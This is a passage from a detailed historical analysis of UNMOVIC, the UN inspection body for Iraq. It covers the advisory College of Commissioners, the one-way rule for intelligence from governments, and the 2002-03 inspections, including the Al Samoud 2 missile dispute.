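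| Officials and state employees from other countries | Kostyantyn Gryshchenko (Ukraine's ambassador to the United States), Cheikh Sylla (Senegal's ambassador to Burkina Faso), Adigun Ade Abiodun (part-time adviser to Nigeria's president), Gunterio Heineken (research institute of Argentina's armed forces) |
| Retired officials | Ronald Cleminson (Canada), Takanori Kazuhara (Japan), Annaswamy Narayana Prasad (India) |
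| Scientists | Reinhard Böhm (Germany), Roque Monteleone-Neto (Brazil), Marjatta Rautio (Finland) |
| UN official | Hannelore Hoppe (Germany), from the UN's disarmament department |

Three of the Council's ten elected members at the time, Argentina, Canada and Ukraine, also had nationals on the College, bringing the total to eight of the Council's 15 members.

No commissioner came from an Arab country. Jayantha Dhanapala, the UN under-secretary-general who gave the briefing, said initial inquiries had suggested that there might be nobody available. He added that, to keep the group balanced, the UN Secretariat had turned down some governments' proposals.

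One reporter at the briefing complained that almost all the commissioners were government officials. Dhanapala replied that eight of them had technical qualifications, and that the Secretariat had found nine of the 16 itself instead of taking government nominees. All 16 would serve "in their individual capacity", with no fixed term. The reporter's complaint could still have been accurate, because a weapons scientist can also work for a ministry, and governments had presumably nominated the other seven.

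Later changes in membership suggest that the permanent members treated their places on the College as national seats, while some of the other places were closer to personal appointments. According to the list that UNMOVIC published, Einhorn, Schulte and Cong had left by 2003. They were replaced by another American (John Wolf, who had also taken over Einhorn's State Department job), another Briton and another Chinese member. But when Rautio, a Finn, resigned in the autumn of 2002, Annan appointed Olga Pellicer of Mexico, which then held an elected seat on the Council.

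Aita, writing for the State Department's news service, had called Einhorn "the U.S. representative" from the start. Fedotov kept his seat on the College after he became Russia's deputy foreign minister. RFE/RL noted that he still held it in early 2005, when Washington was discussing ending the inspections with other Council members.

Resolution 1284 placed UNMOVIC's staff under Article 100, but its paragraph on the commissioners does not bar them from taking instructions from governments. Nothing in the resolution prevented Einhorn from advising the US government on what he had heard in a session.

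### UNSCOM's commissioners

UNSCOM also had 20 commissioners besides its chairman. A United Nations history of UNSCOM describes them as members of the Commission itself, so they formally had a higher standing than the College, but they met only about twice a year to discuss policy and assess results. They last met in October 1998, 14 months before UNSCOM ended, so they did not meet to discuss Butler's report of December 1998, which Malaysia's ambassador blamed for the bombing of Iraq.

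UNMOVIC's College had to meet at least four times a year, because the Council now wanted a written report every three months. UNSCOM's chairman had submitted two reports a year.

Twelve of UNSCOM's 20 commissioners came from Europe and four from the developing world (China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Venezuela). Of the College's 16 members, seven were European and six came from developing countries. Rice noted that UNSCOM's commissioners had mostly been technical experts, whereas the College included several career diplomats. McMahon (2000) also reported that the College had fewer technical experts, although Dhanapala insisted that the level of expertise had not fallen. Three of the new commissioners, including Cleminson and Rautio, had served on UNSCOM.

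By 1999, UNSCOM's difficulties with the Council were mainly political. Diplomats were less able than chemists to spot a mistake in an estimate of missing nerve agent, but they could warn Blix how Moscow or Washington would read a sentence in his report.

### Advice or control

Under UN Security Council Resolution 1284, the College of Commissioners was to review how the resolution was being carried out and give UNMOVIC's chairman "professional advice and guidance", including on significant policy decisions and written reports. The British Iraq Inquiry was wrong to write that UNMOVIC "was to be controlled by a College of Commissioners". On another page, the Inquiry summarises the resolution in almost the resolution's own words.

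Blix's organisational plan, which reached the Council as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000), made the Executive Chairman responsible to the Council for everything UNMOVIC did and gave him "authority and overall control" of its work. The Council approved the plan. According to Rice, Blix had already told reporters on the day he took office that the College was advisory and that he would make all final decisions.

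UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002) states that the chairman "must consult" the commissioners on written reports. But the resolution does not define a significant policy decision, so Blix had considerable freedom over what else to bring to them. He also chaired their meetings, and the College's secretary worked in his office, drafting the agenda and summarising the discussions. Dhanapala said that Blix would decide how to use the commissioners, who would attend only meetings he organised.

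The Amorim panel had wanted a stronger group of commissioners than the Council created. The Council gave the group no power to overrule the chairman and no role in handling Iraq's complaints.

### From draft to Council

The heads of the analysis and planning divisions drafted each quarterly report. Blix then reviewed the draft and put it before the commissioners. Two other inspectorates, the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, sent observers to their sessions.

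After the session, Blix finalized the report and sent it to Secretary-General Annan, who passed it to the Council as an annex to a short covering note. Under the plan, Annan had no part in writing or approving the report. Blix also briefed the Council in person.

The College met only a few days before a report was issued. It met on 21 and 22 February 2001, and the fourth quarterly report is dated 27 February. In 2003 it met on 24 and 25 February, and the twelfth report went to the Council on 28 February. According to an UNMOVIC chronology, the College next met on 28 May 2003, Blix submitted the thirteenth report only two days later, and he briefed the Council on 5 June. A few days were enough to change the wording or add a paragraph but hardly enough to redo an assessment, so a commissioner who wanted a different analysis had to ask for it months ahead.

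Blix could also reach the Council without going through the College. He briefed the Council's president every month, and his plan allowed him to take urgent matters directly to the Council. His duty to consult the College applied to written reports, but many of his most important statements in early 2003 were oral.

### The College at work

For the first two and a half years the commissioners mainly discussed preparations. In November 2000 they supported UNMOVIC's principles for taking and analysing samples (UNMOVIC, 2000). In February 2001 they discussed a draft of the inspectors' handbook, the use of aerial and satellite pictures, and how to protect confidential information.

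The commissioners also had their clearest recorded disagreement at that February session. UNMOVIC's staff were compiling an inventory of unresolved disarmament issues, from which they would later choose the key remaining tasks for Iraq, and they showed the College their method and some examples. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary General* (2001), Blix reported that the commissioners welcomed the work but asked for further work that took into account "the different views expressed during the discussion". The commissioners wanted the staff to explain how significant each issue was and how Iraq might resolve it. Blix did not say who had disagreed or about what.

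The College met more often as the crisis over Iraq grew. The table shows the sessions that UNMOVIC listed from August 2002 to May 2003 and the events that followed them.

| College session | Next event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 August 2002 (regular) | Tenth quarterly report, September |
| 18 October 2002 (special) | Council adopts Resolution 1441, 8 November |
| 26 November 2002 (regular) | Inspections resume, 27 November |
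| 23 January 2003 (special) | Blix briefs the Council, 27 January |
| 12 February 2003 (special) | Blix briefs the Council in open session, 14 February |
| 24–25 February 2003 (regular) | Twelfth quarterly report, 28 February |
| 28 May 2003 (regular) | Thirteenth quarterly report, 30 May |

At its August session, the College "expressed its support for and confidence in" Blix regarding his talks with Iraq that summer and his frequent statements to the press, UN News' *Iraq* (2002) reported. It also regretted that Iraq had still not accepted inspections on the Council's terms. This public support was useful to Blix because officials from all five permanent members sat on the College. But the College met behind closed doors and its statement appeared in Blix's own quarterly report, so the record would not necessarily show a commissioner's doubts about him.

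In January and February 2003 Blix called special sessions of the College shortly before two oral briefings, although the resolution did not require him to. At the first, the commissioners reviewed the inspectors' work in Iraq, according to UN News' *Blix meets with Commissioners ahead of his briefing to Security Council* (2003). At the second, they discussed his latest trip to Baghdad and what he would tell the Council, according to a UN spokesman's account in UN News' *Blix meets UNMOVIC's Commissioners ahead of Security Council briefing* (2003). The College did not meet between 26 November 2002 and 23 January 2003, so Blix gave the Council his first assessments of Iraq's weapons declaration, on 19 December and 9 January, without such a session.

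### Choosing Iraq's remaining tasks

By February 2003 the staff had turned the inventory into a long paper that grouped the unresolved issues into "clusters" and described what Iraq could do about each. The College discussed the draft on 24 and 25 February. According to UNMOVIC's twelfth quarterly report, *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003), the commissioners praised the draft for indicating the actions Iraq could take and had until 3 March to send further comments.

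This was close to what they had asked for two years earlier, and it is the best evidence that they influenced UNMOVIC's work. Their influence may have been small, because Resolution 1284 already required UNMOVIC to tell Iraq precisely what it had to do, and the staff would probably have written something similar anyway.

Governments were also discussing the paper with Blix directly. In his memoir, which the Iraq Inquiry cites, Blix wrote that on 17 February he worked out how the Council might use the clusters. He put his ideas into a draft resolution and a background paper and gave both to Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador, who passed them to the Americans. The College did not meet for another week. According to a British report summarised by the Iraq Inquiry, the deputy US ambassador, James Cunningham, said he would not oppose releasing the clusters paper as long as the list of key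 remaining tasks was not released with it.

The College's part in choosing the tasks is harder to establish. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, Blix told European Union ambassadors on 28 February that the work programme containing the tasks would be fairly short but that the commissioners "had still to take a view". He submitted the programme on 17 March, the day before the inspectors left Iraq. UNMOVIC's list shows no College session between 25 February and 28 May. If the commissioners took a view before Blix submitted the programme, they must have given it informally, for example by letter or telephone. The Council would have made the formal decision in any case.

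### A check, a buffer or a way in for governments

When the Council created the College, the Arms Control Association suggested that commissioners might act as envoys between Council members and UNMOVIC, settling conflicts before they reached the Council. It saw that this role could also let the Council influence UNMOVIC directly. The Dutch ambassador's warning about micromanagement was a stronger version of this worry.

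The College was a weak check on the chairman. It could make Blix explain himself at least every three months, which UNSCOM's commissioners had met too rarely to do with Butler, but it could not stop a report. A dissatisfied commissioner from a permanent member could still complain to their government, which had a veto on the Council, and that possibility probably restrained Blix more than any of the College's own rules.

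The College worked better as a buffer while little was happening in Iraq. It let Blix hear objections in private and showed that officials from rival governments could support the same approach. By early 2003 national leaders had taken up the dispute, and the commissioners could do little about it. Blix was meeting the British prime minister and the French president in person, so their governments did not need commissioners to pass on their views.

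There is little sign that national politics distorted the reports. British diplomats noticed that the report of 28 February 2003 reached no explicit conclusion on whether Iraq was cooperating on substance. Blix told the European ambassadors that day that grading Iraq's cooperation was the Council's job, though a divided College could have produced the same caution. The report was also blunt on points that helped each side of the debate over an invasion. It credited Iraq with giving prompt access to sites and called the results of disarmament "very limited so far".

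The College only advised Blix, so its members could argue over a draft for a day or two before he sent it to the Council. If the College had controlled UNMOVIC, officials from Washington, London, Paris, Moscow and Beijing would have had to agree on each report while their governments could not agree on what to do about Iraq.

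## How UNMOVIC handled intelligence from governments

UNMOVIC could never have hired enough inspectors to search all of Iraq, so Blix wanted intelligence from governments, whose satellites, defectors and intercepted calls might help inspectors decide where to look. But he set strict terms for accepting it, because working too closely with intelligence agencies had exposed UNSCOM to charges of spying.

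### The one-way rule

Under paragraph 37 of UNMOVIC's organisational plan, only the Executive Chairman and the Office for Outside Information, which also studied published sources, could receive intelligence from governments. The head of the office had to analyse each item critically and judge whether it would help an inspection. This official belonged to the Division of Information but could share sensitive material only with the chairman and people the chairman named, so even the head of the division had no automatic right to see it. The flow of intelligence "must be one-way only" and had to concern matters within UNMOVIC's mandate.

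Blix wanted to avoid a practice he had seen at UNSCOM. He told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that UNSCOM's teams had travelled through Gateway, an office at an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed on the way into Iraq and debriefed on the way out. His plan still proposed a field office in Bahrain, but UNMOVIC eventually used Cyprus instead. The move probably mattered as much as the written rule, because intelligence agencies would most like to question inspectors who have just left a site.

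The same paragraph allowed "dialogue with providers", so that UNMOVIC could clarify a report or indicate what kind of information it needed. Some exchange was unavoidable, because a report that Iraq had hidden equipment in a large industrial compound is of little use if inspectors can't ask which building. But if inspectors ask for newer pictures of one factory, the intelligence agency learns which factory interests them, and a question asked after a visit may suggest what they found there. The plan did not define the line between clarifying a report and reporting back to the provider.

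In practice UNMOVIC seems to have gone beyond clarification. Blix said in 2010 that "we probably told those who gave us the intelligence" whether it had led to anything. He added that a more rigid chairman would have told them to wait for his reports to the Security Council. The Iraq Inquiry described a stricter arrangement, in which agencies could supply information but could not expect any in return. Both accounts can be true if UNMOVIC often answered agencies without being obliged to. Telling an agency that a site it had named was empty also conceded much less than letting it question a whole team about everything they saw in Iraq.

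### From a tip to a search

On 16 January 2003, inspectors searched the home of an Iraqi scientist and found documents about Iraq's nuclear programme from before 1991. British intelligence had supplied the lead, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

Under Blix's plan, a lead like this would go to him or to the Office for Outside Information. The official there would compare it with what UNMOVIC already knew and, if necessary, ask London for more detail. If the lead looked useful, Blix would decide who else could see it. The planning division would then propose a date and a team. Because of the plan's need-to-know rule, some members of the team might not know why they were going to a particular house. The rule protected the agency's source and helped keep the inspection a surprise.

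On the evening before an inspection, the chief inspector told the Iraqis when and from where the team would leave so that they could send a minder, but he did not tell them the destination. Blix said UNMOVIC never saw any sign that the Iraqis had known a destination in advance.

Blix told the Council on 14 February that the documents found in the search concerned laser enrichment of uranium, as the Iraq Inquiry records. Iraq should have declared them, but they were old and did not show that it had restarted the programme.

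UNMOVIC used intelligence to assess Iraq's weapons as well as to choose inspection sites. According to an account published by the Acronym Institute, UNMOVIC's working paper of 6 March 2003 on unresolved disarmament issues relied on overhead images, published material, information from suppliers and intelligence for the years before inspections resumed. A poor intelligence report could therefore affect UNMOVIC's view of Iraq's weapons even if it never led inspectors to the wrong site.

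### What the tips produced

Blix later gave totals for the sites that governments had suggested. William Ehrman and Tim Dowse, two British officials, provided the Iraq Inquiry with figures for Britain's tips. The American figures come from a CIA letter that Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, put into the Congressional Record with a speech (Levin 2004, *Flawed Intelligence Assessments*).

| Who counted | Whose tips | Sites suggested | Sites inspected | Sites with a result |
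|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blix, 2010, to the Iraq Inquiry | All governments | About 100 | About 30 | No total given |
| Ehrman and Dowse, to the Iraq Inquiry | Britain | 19 | About 10 | 4 |
| The Iraq Inquiry's own report | Britain | 19 | 7, plus one partly and one with ground-penetrating radar | 2 finds by mid-February 2003 |
| CIA, quoted by Levin | United States | 67, at the CIA's own initiative | Not given | Not given |

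Blix's total of about 100 is plausible. The American and British figures add up to 86, though the two countries may have named some of the same places. The CIA also sent further information when UNMOVIC asked for it. Blix's figure for inspected sites varied a little. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information in buildup* gave his earlier estimate as around three dozen.

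British accounts differ on how many of the sites Britain recommended the inspectors visited. According to a defence intelligence note of 12 February 2003, summarised by the Iraq Inquiry, they had visited all but one. Ehrman thought they never visited about nine of the 19, mostly because time ran out. Britain may have suggested more sites after the note, or the note may have included short visits that others left out.

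Blix was also inconsistent about the results. In June 2003 he said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites, and nothing related to weapons of mass destruction, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). An article published by the IAEA listed the three finds as nuclear documents, rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads. But in 2010 Blix said the inspectors had found the warheads on their own, at a depot Iraq had declared. That leaves two finds from intelligence, the documents and some illegally imported missile engines, and he thought both tips had come from Britain. Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), also said that British intelligence had led to two of UNMOVIC's three finds. Dowse reached four by adding two cases of illegal imports unrelated to weapons of mass destruction.

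No account attributes either of the two main finds to an American tip. Blix had little patience with officials who boasted of four hits in ten, and said they should ask what the hits were.

Even so, British tips were probably a better guide than chance. By 12 February inspectors had made more than 550 visits. About ten sites from British tips had produced two of the three main finds, while all the other visits had produced one. This comparison overstates the tips' value, because inspectors spent much of the first six weeks getting to know sites and checking equipment that UNSCOM had tagged. British officials also listed smaller discoveries, including undeclared rocket nozzles and a small quantity of chemicals usable in making chemical weapons. The intelligence was still fairly good for finding things Iraq had failed to declare, but it was useless for finding weapons that, as later searches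 indicated, Iraq no longer had.

Blix thought that sites without banned weapons were informative too. He told the Council that some searches had found conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary weapons and that such movements did not necessarily involve banned ones. MI6 drew a different conclusion from similar evidence. It told Downing Street in an update on 12 February that Iraq had often concealed something else where there were no banned weapons, and that "Our inspections have revealed the Iraqi game". The inspections were UNMOVIC's, but the phrase shows how easily an agency could come to regard searches based on its tips as its own.

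### Surveillance flights

The plan gave UNMOVIC the right to fly over Iraq in its own aircraft, but it needed planes from governments for high-altitude photography. The United States offered U-2 spy planes, which had also flown for UNSCOM. Iraq said it could not guarantee their safety while American and British aircraft patrolled the no-fly zones. Blix complained to the Council about this in January 2003. Iraq accepted the flights on 10 February, and the first U-2 flew a week later. French Mirage aircraft then joined the flights.

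These flights made the one-way rule harder to keep, because UNMOVIC had to tell the American operators what it wanted photographed, and they presumably saw the pictures as well. UNMOVIC could limit its dependence on Washington by using several suppliers. Blix said it received overhead pictures from the United States and France, bought others commercially, which had not been possible in the 1990s, and employed its own specialists to interpret them.

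Those specialists were useful when Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented American intelligence to the Council on 5 February. Powell showed satellite pictures of a munitions depot and argued that Iraq had cleaned it up before an inspection. Analysts had identified trucks there as chemical decontamination vehicles. Blix could not disprove Powell's claim, but he replied on 14 February that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that Iraq could just as easily have been moving munitions as a matter of routine.

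### Complaints from both sides

Blix recalled that towards the end, American officials who wanted to discredit UNMOVIC accused it of failing to report drones and a device for spreading chemical weapons. His staff told him they were already examining both and did not consider them significant. According to the transcript published by CNN (2003), he told the Council on 7 March that inspectors were collecting data on the range and other capabilities of Iraq's remotely piloted vehicles. He had not hidden the drones, though the Americans could fairly complain that he had given them little prominence.

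Reports of hostility at higher levels are less certain. RFE/RL noted newspaper accounts that senior Bush administration officials blamed Blix for being too soft on Iraq. John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the UN, denied any personal animosity and praised Blix's professionalism.

According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, British defence intelligence staff believed that mistakes had caused at least two inspections to miss concealed material, but they considered UNMOVIC capable of thorough work and receptive to British advice. They also believed that Iraq had noticed which inspections followed tips and was now keeping banned material in one place for no more than 24 hours. This explanation was difficult to test, because inspectors could find an empty building whether or not Iraq had moved material out of it.

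The inspectors complained mainly about the quality of the intelligence. In his memoir, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, Blix says he told Tony Blair on 20 February that only three intelligence-led searches had produced any result. In June he said he had been "disappointed" by what he received from the United States and Britain, as Penketh (2003) reported in *Blix*. However, in remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), he said that even in March 2003 UNMOVIC could not rule out the existence of weapons that Iraq had failed to account for.

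Washington also held some information back. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress in February 2003 that the agency had briefed the inspectors on all its high-value and moderate-value suspect sites. The CIA's letter of January 2004 showed that the agency had ranked 105 sites as high or medium priority and shared information on 84 of them. It had supplied full briefing packages for only 51.

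The CIA said that the inspectors already knew many of the sites on its larger list of 150, and that it had concentrated on those where it had new information. This was a reasonable way to choose tips, but Tenet's "all" was still false. Levin was right about the 21 missing sites, as the CIA's own numbers show. He suspected that an honest answer would have made it harder to end inspections and go to war, but admitted that he could only speculate about Tenet's motive.

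The agencies that did share intelligence had their own reasons. In his update of 12 February, Dearlove hoped that a search would lead either to a find or to "a solid refusal of entry", either of which would have strengthened the British case against Iraq. Eight days later, MI6 said it had asked its best sources to help produce a major find within two weeks. The one-way rule could not stop a government from trying to steer inspectors with the tips it chose to send, so UNMOVIC had to judge each tip itself.

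### The bugging allegations

In February 2004 Clare Short, who had resigned from Blair's cabinet after the invasion, told BBC radio that she had read transcripts of Kofi Annan's conversations. Blair called her irresponsible but would not confirm or deny the claim. The Australian broadcaster ABC then reported, citing unnamed sources, that intelligence agencies had monitored Blix's mobile phone whenever he was in Iraq. Blix told the Guardian that he had suspected bugging at his home and office, but he had no proof.

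The evidence that the United States planned to eavesdrop on diplomats is better. In January 2003 the US National Security Agency asked its British counterpart to help monitor Security Council delegations before a possible vote on war. Katharine Gun, a British translator, admitted leaking the message, and prosecutors later dropped the case against her. The message concerned national delegations, so it is not evidence that anyone bugged the inspectors.

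Blix also told the Guardian that John Wolf, the American official on the College of Commissioners, had shown him photographs of a drone and a bomb and would not say how he had obtained them. Blix believed the photographs came from inside UNMOVIC. A member of staff could have passed them on, so they are not proof of bugging either. But if Blix was right about their source, information had reached Washington in spite of his rule.

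### Whether the rule was worth its cost

The rule did more to protect UNMOVIC's standing than its secrets. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein still accused the inspectors of intelligence work, but UNMOVIC had no scandal comparable to UNSCOM's. Blix could also challenge Powell in public without seeming to speak for a rival intelligence service. UN contracts and the move away from Gateway also helped protect UNMOVIC's standing.

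There is only weak evidence that the one-way rule discouraged agencies from sharing intelligence in 2002 and 2003, although in theory an agency that gets little back has less reason to share. MI6 alone gave UN inspectors about 170 reports between December 2000 and March 2003, and the CIA did not cite the rule in its letter as a reason for withholding sites. The British and US governments badly wanted the inspectors to find something, which was probably incentive enough. A government with less at stake might have shared less.

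Blix later wanted inspectors and intelligence services to work more closely together. He said in DW's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq* that satellites show roofs but not what is under them, while the agencies had spies and electronic eavesdropping that inspectors lacked. More feedback could, in principle, also have helped the agencies spot unreliable sources, although the British already knew that most of their tips had led nowhere. Ehrman said the British accepted the inspectors' word when a search found nothing, but Dowse said they still did not believe the weapons were gone.

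## The inspections of November 2002 to March 2003

UNMOVIC resumed inspections in Iraq on 27 November 2002, nineteen days after the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. For the next 16 weeks, it worked under the competing demands of Resolution 1441 and the earlier Resolution 1284.

### What Resolution 1441 added

Resolution 1284 had already given UNMOVIC the right to go anywhere in Iraq and to interview anyone under the government's authority. Resolution 1441 removed the exceptions, overriding the special procedures the UN had agreed with Iraq in February 1998 for visits to eight presidential sites. Inspectors could now enter those sites on the same terms as any other. The resolution also explicitly gave them access to underground facilities, and let them choose whether to interview someone inside or outside Iraq and whether to allow an Iraqi official in the room.

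The Council also gave Iraq 30 days to hand over a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. Inspections had to restart within 45 days, and the inspectors had to report to the Council 60 days after that. The main deadlines in Resolution 1284 had begun only once inspectors were working in Iraq, so Iraq had been able to delay them by refusing entry.

The largest change was the threat to Iraq if it did not comply. The Council declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, a legal term for a violation serious enough to put the 1991 ceasefire in doubt. False statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach. Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, had to report any interference immediately to the Council, which would then meet at once. The Council also reminded Iraq of its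 earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

The Council had not settled what would happen at that meeting. On the day of the vote, China, France and Russia issued a joint statement that the resolution excluded any "automaticity in the use of force". Council members had agreed on the inspectors' powers but not on how to respond if the inspectors reported that Iraq was not complying.

Under Resolution 1284, Iraq could get sanctions suspended by cooperating for 120 days and making progress on its remaining tasks. Resolution 1441 required it to cooperate immediately, unconditionally and actively, so slow progress that might have led to a suspension under Resolution 1284 might now count as defiance.

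### From the gate to the daily statement

Planners chose the site, and the chief inspector kept the destination from the Iraqis, so site staff usually learned of an inspection only when the team arrived. UNMOVIC had eight helicopters for distant sites and, from January, a field office in the northern city of Mosul. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the Iraqis let teams in promptly in virtually all cases, including on holidays.

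At sites UNSCOM had known, the inspectors began with "re-baselining", which meant updating records from 1998. They noted what each building was for and what it contained, checked the machines that UNSCOM had tagged, and attached new tags and seals. They looked for good places to install cameras, took samples, and asked the staff about past and present work. At a munitions depot they could use an ultrasonic detector to examine the inside of an unopened warhead. At some sites they dragged ground-penetrating radar over the soil to look for buried equipment.

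By the end of February inspectors had collected more than 200 chemical and more than 100 biological samples. UNMOVIC's laboratory in Baghdad screened three quarters of them. The results so far agreed with what Iraq had declared. Inspectors sent their findings to New York for analysis, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA issued joint press statements on the day's work. According to the statement for 10 March, a team destroyed six missiles at a military site in Taji and erased the launch software from a command vehicle (IAEA, 2003).

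Perricos later told the Council that UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, between 27 November and 17 March (UN Security Council, *5710th meeting*, 2007). It averaged between six and seven inspections a day. According to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), 30 percent of the inspections concerned missiles, 28 percent biological weapons and 22 percent chemical weapons, and mixed teams did the rest. The IAEA made another 237 inspections at 148 sites.

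UN inspectors had already been to 323 of UNMOVIC's 411 sites before 1999, so much of the work went into recovering knowledge that the UN had lost in four years away. UNMOVIC counted only 44 new sites in its report of 28 February. The other half of the final 88 came in the last few weeks, so the search for unknown sites was just getting started when it stopped.

The monitoring system was further behind, with its cameras still in Cyprus awaiting shipment at the end of February. UNMOVIC never reported that the reinforced system was fully operational, so the 120-day test of Iraq's cooperation never began.

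UNMOVIC then had 202 people in Iraq, including 84 inspectors, while one group was replacing another. Blix thought he needed somewhat more staff, but he did not consider this the main shortage. In his briefing of 7 March, published by CNN, he said he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

### The declaration of 7 December

Iraq delivered its declaration on time. With supporting documents, it ran to more than 12,000 pages. UNMOVIC's experts found that the biological part was essentially a rearrangement of Iraq's 1997 version. The chemical and missile parts largely followed declarations from 1996. Iraq had added some explanation of what happened to its chemical precursors, but not enough to settle any open question. The useful new material concerned civilian biology and recent missile projects.

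In February 1999 Iraq gave the Amorim panel a document showing that it had imported about 650 kilograms of a particular batch of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. When Iraq resubmitted the document in December 2002, the table showing this import was missing and the pages had been renumbered, so the omission looked deliberate. Blix told the Council on 27 January that the missing quantity would be enough to produce about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax, according to the text in The Independent. It was a strange thing to hide, since the UN already had the original table. Blix was right to raise it, but Iraq's clumsy attempt to hide an import the UN knew about is weak evidence that it had a secret stock.

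Iraq declared no banned activity for the years since 1998, so inspectors had very little to check. When Iraq had admitted to a programme, they could compare its figures for imports, production and destruction and ask about the differences. Now they had to verify that no banned activity had taken place. Several governments told UNMOVIC, for example, that Iraq had built small biological factories on sets of three trucks. UNMOVIC's working document *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) pointed out that Iraq had many thousands of suitable vehicles, and that workers could dismantle such a factory and use the parts for something innocent. It proposed movable road checkpoints, with helicopters and drones to follow suspicious traffic. In initial checks, inspectors found no mobile factories. They also found no underground ones, though UNMOVIC conceded that they might have missed a hidden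 entrance.

On 16 January an UNMOVIC chemical team at the Al Ukhaidhir military stores found undeclared, empty 122-millimetre rocket warheads of a type made to carry chemical agents. Iraq appointed a commission to search its other depots, and the commission reported four more at Al Taji. UNMOVIC's inspectors then found another two at the same depot, which suggested that the Iraqi search had not been thorough. Arms Control Today put the final count at 14 found by UNMOVIC and four by Iraq. The warheads seemed to date from before 1990 and held no agent. They were of little military use, but Iraq should have declared them.

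### Private interviews

Iraq said that it had destroyed most of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, without international supervision, and that it had destroyed most of the records. Witnesses were therefore among the few remaining sources of evidence, but the new powers in Resolution 1441 achieved least in this area.

By the end of February UNMOVIC had asked 28 people to come to interviews in Baghdad without an Iraqi observer. At first all refused. At talks on 19 and 20 January the Iraqi government promised to "encourage" people to accept, and just before Blix's next visit in February it announced that three had changed their minds. Others wanted a tape recorder or an Iraqi witness in the room, which would have let the government learn what they had said. A joint statement from early March on the IAEA website recorded the eighth private interview since 28 February and added that four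 others had not taken place because of the interviewees' conditions.

Inspectors requested 54 private interviews and held 14, at least eight of them in the last three weeks. At the end of February, UNMOVIC was still working out how it might conduct interviews abroad.

Iraq's lists of names were incomplete too. Iraq named fewer than 132 experts and technicians for its entire former chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's database listed more than 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at the Muthanna establishment alone. In February Iraq finally supplied the names of people who had taken part in the destruction of 1991. Some of them had worked on disposing of anthrax, but inspectors left before they could interview them.

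More interviews might not have settled much. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said on 5 June that they might have helped with some of the open issues, but that Iraq's totalitarian government "continued to cast a shadow" on the credibility of all interviews. Private interviews did not protect scientists or their families after the inspectors left.

### The Al Samoud 2 missile

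Resolution 687 allowed Iraq to keep ballistic missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres. Iraq used this allowance to develop the Al Samoud, a surface-to-surface missile powered by the engine of the SA-2, or Volga, an anti-aircraft missile that Iraq had bought in the 1970s. In June 2001 its engineers began to widen the Al Samoud's body from 500 to 760 millimetres, and called the new version the Al Samoud 2. UNSCOM had told Iraq in 1994 to keep the diameter of such missiles below 600 millimetres, and in 1997 had forbidden it to put Volga engines in ballistic missiles.

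Iraq itself supplied the evidence that the missile flew too far, declaring 23 test flights, of which 13 went beyond 150 kilometres and the longest reached 183. A second missile, the solid-fuelled Al Fatah, had reached 161 kilometres. On 27 January Blix told the Council that both might be "prima facie cases of proscribed systems" but needed further technical study, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*.

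He put the question to a panel of outside experts, who met in New York on 10 and 11 February. They came from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States. Russia had also nominated an expert, but he could not attend.

The panel considered how far each missile was inherently capable of flying, a stricter test than how far Iraq said it would fly. A missile's range depends heavily on its fuel load and the weight of its warhead, and the owner can change both. UNMOVIC's working document gives the example of an earlier Iraqi design, the G-1. Iraq claimed that the G-1 stayed within the 150-kilometre limit with a 450-kilogram warhead and a reduced fuel load. But Iraq admitted that it had never installed the smaller fuel tanks, and even with them the missile would have exceeded the limit if fitted with a lighter warhead.

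The experts concluded on this test that every variant of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed the limit, so the missile was illegal. They did not condemn the Al Fatah, although one had flown 161 kilometres, because they needed better data to judge its capability. This difference suggests that they were judging the missiles on engineering grounds and not simply looking for a violation.

On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to begin destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles by 1 March. The order also covered some chambers for casting large solid-fuel rocket motors. UNSCOM had destroyed these chambers years earlier, but Iraq had since repaired them. Iraq began the destruction on 1 March. It destroyed nine missiles in a single day early in March, according to UN News (2003), and had destroyed 72 by the time the inspectors stopped work.

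| Item | Destroyed | Still to destroy in mid-March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Al Samoud 2 missiles | 72 | 25 |
| Launchers | 3 | 6 |
| Volga engines | 5 | 326 |
| Warheads | 47 or 74 | 38 |

The figures come from Arms Control Today's summary of UNMOVIC's May report, except the lower warhead count, which comes from the joint statement of 17 March published by the IAEA (2003). Nobody has explained the difference, and a typist may have swapped the digits.

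The missIles in the table add up to 97, although Iraq had declared a total production of 76. Blix told the Council in June that Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 missiles it declared as deployed. The 25 missiles that remained were therefore the rest of the deployed ones, and the other 22 that Iraq destroyed presumably came from factories or stores. Perricos's statement that Iraq had destroyed two thirds of the missiles matches the figures for deployed missiles.

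Iraq had declared 131 imported Volga engines, but inspectors then found 231 at one missile facility. Further Iraqi information raised the total to about 380, all smuggled in breach of the arms embargo. About 98 percent of the engines marked for destruction had not been destroyed when the inspections ended.

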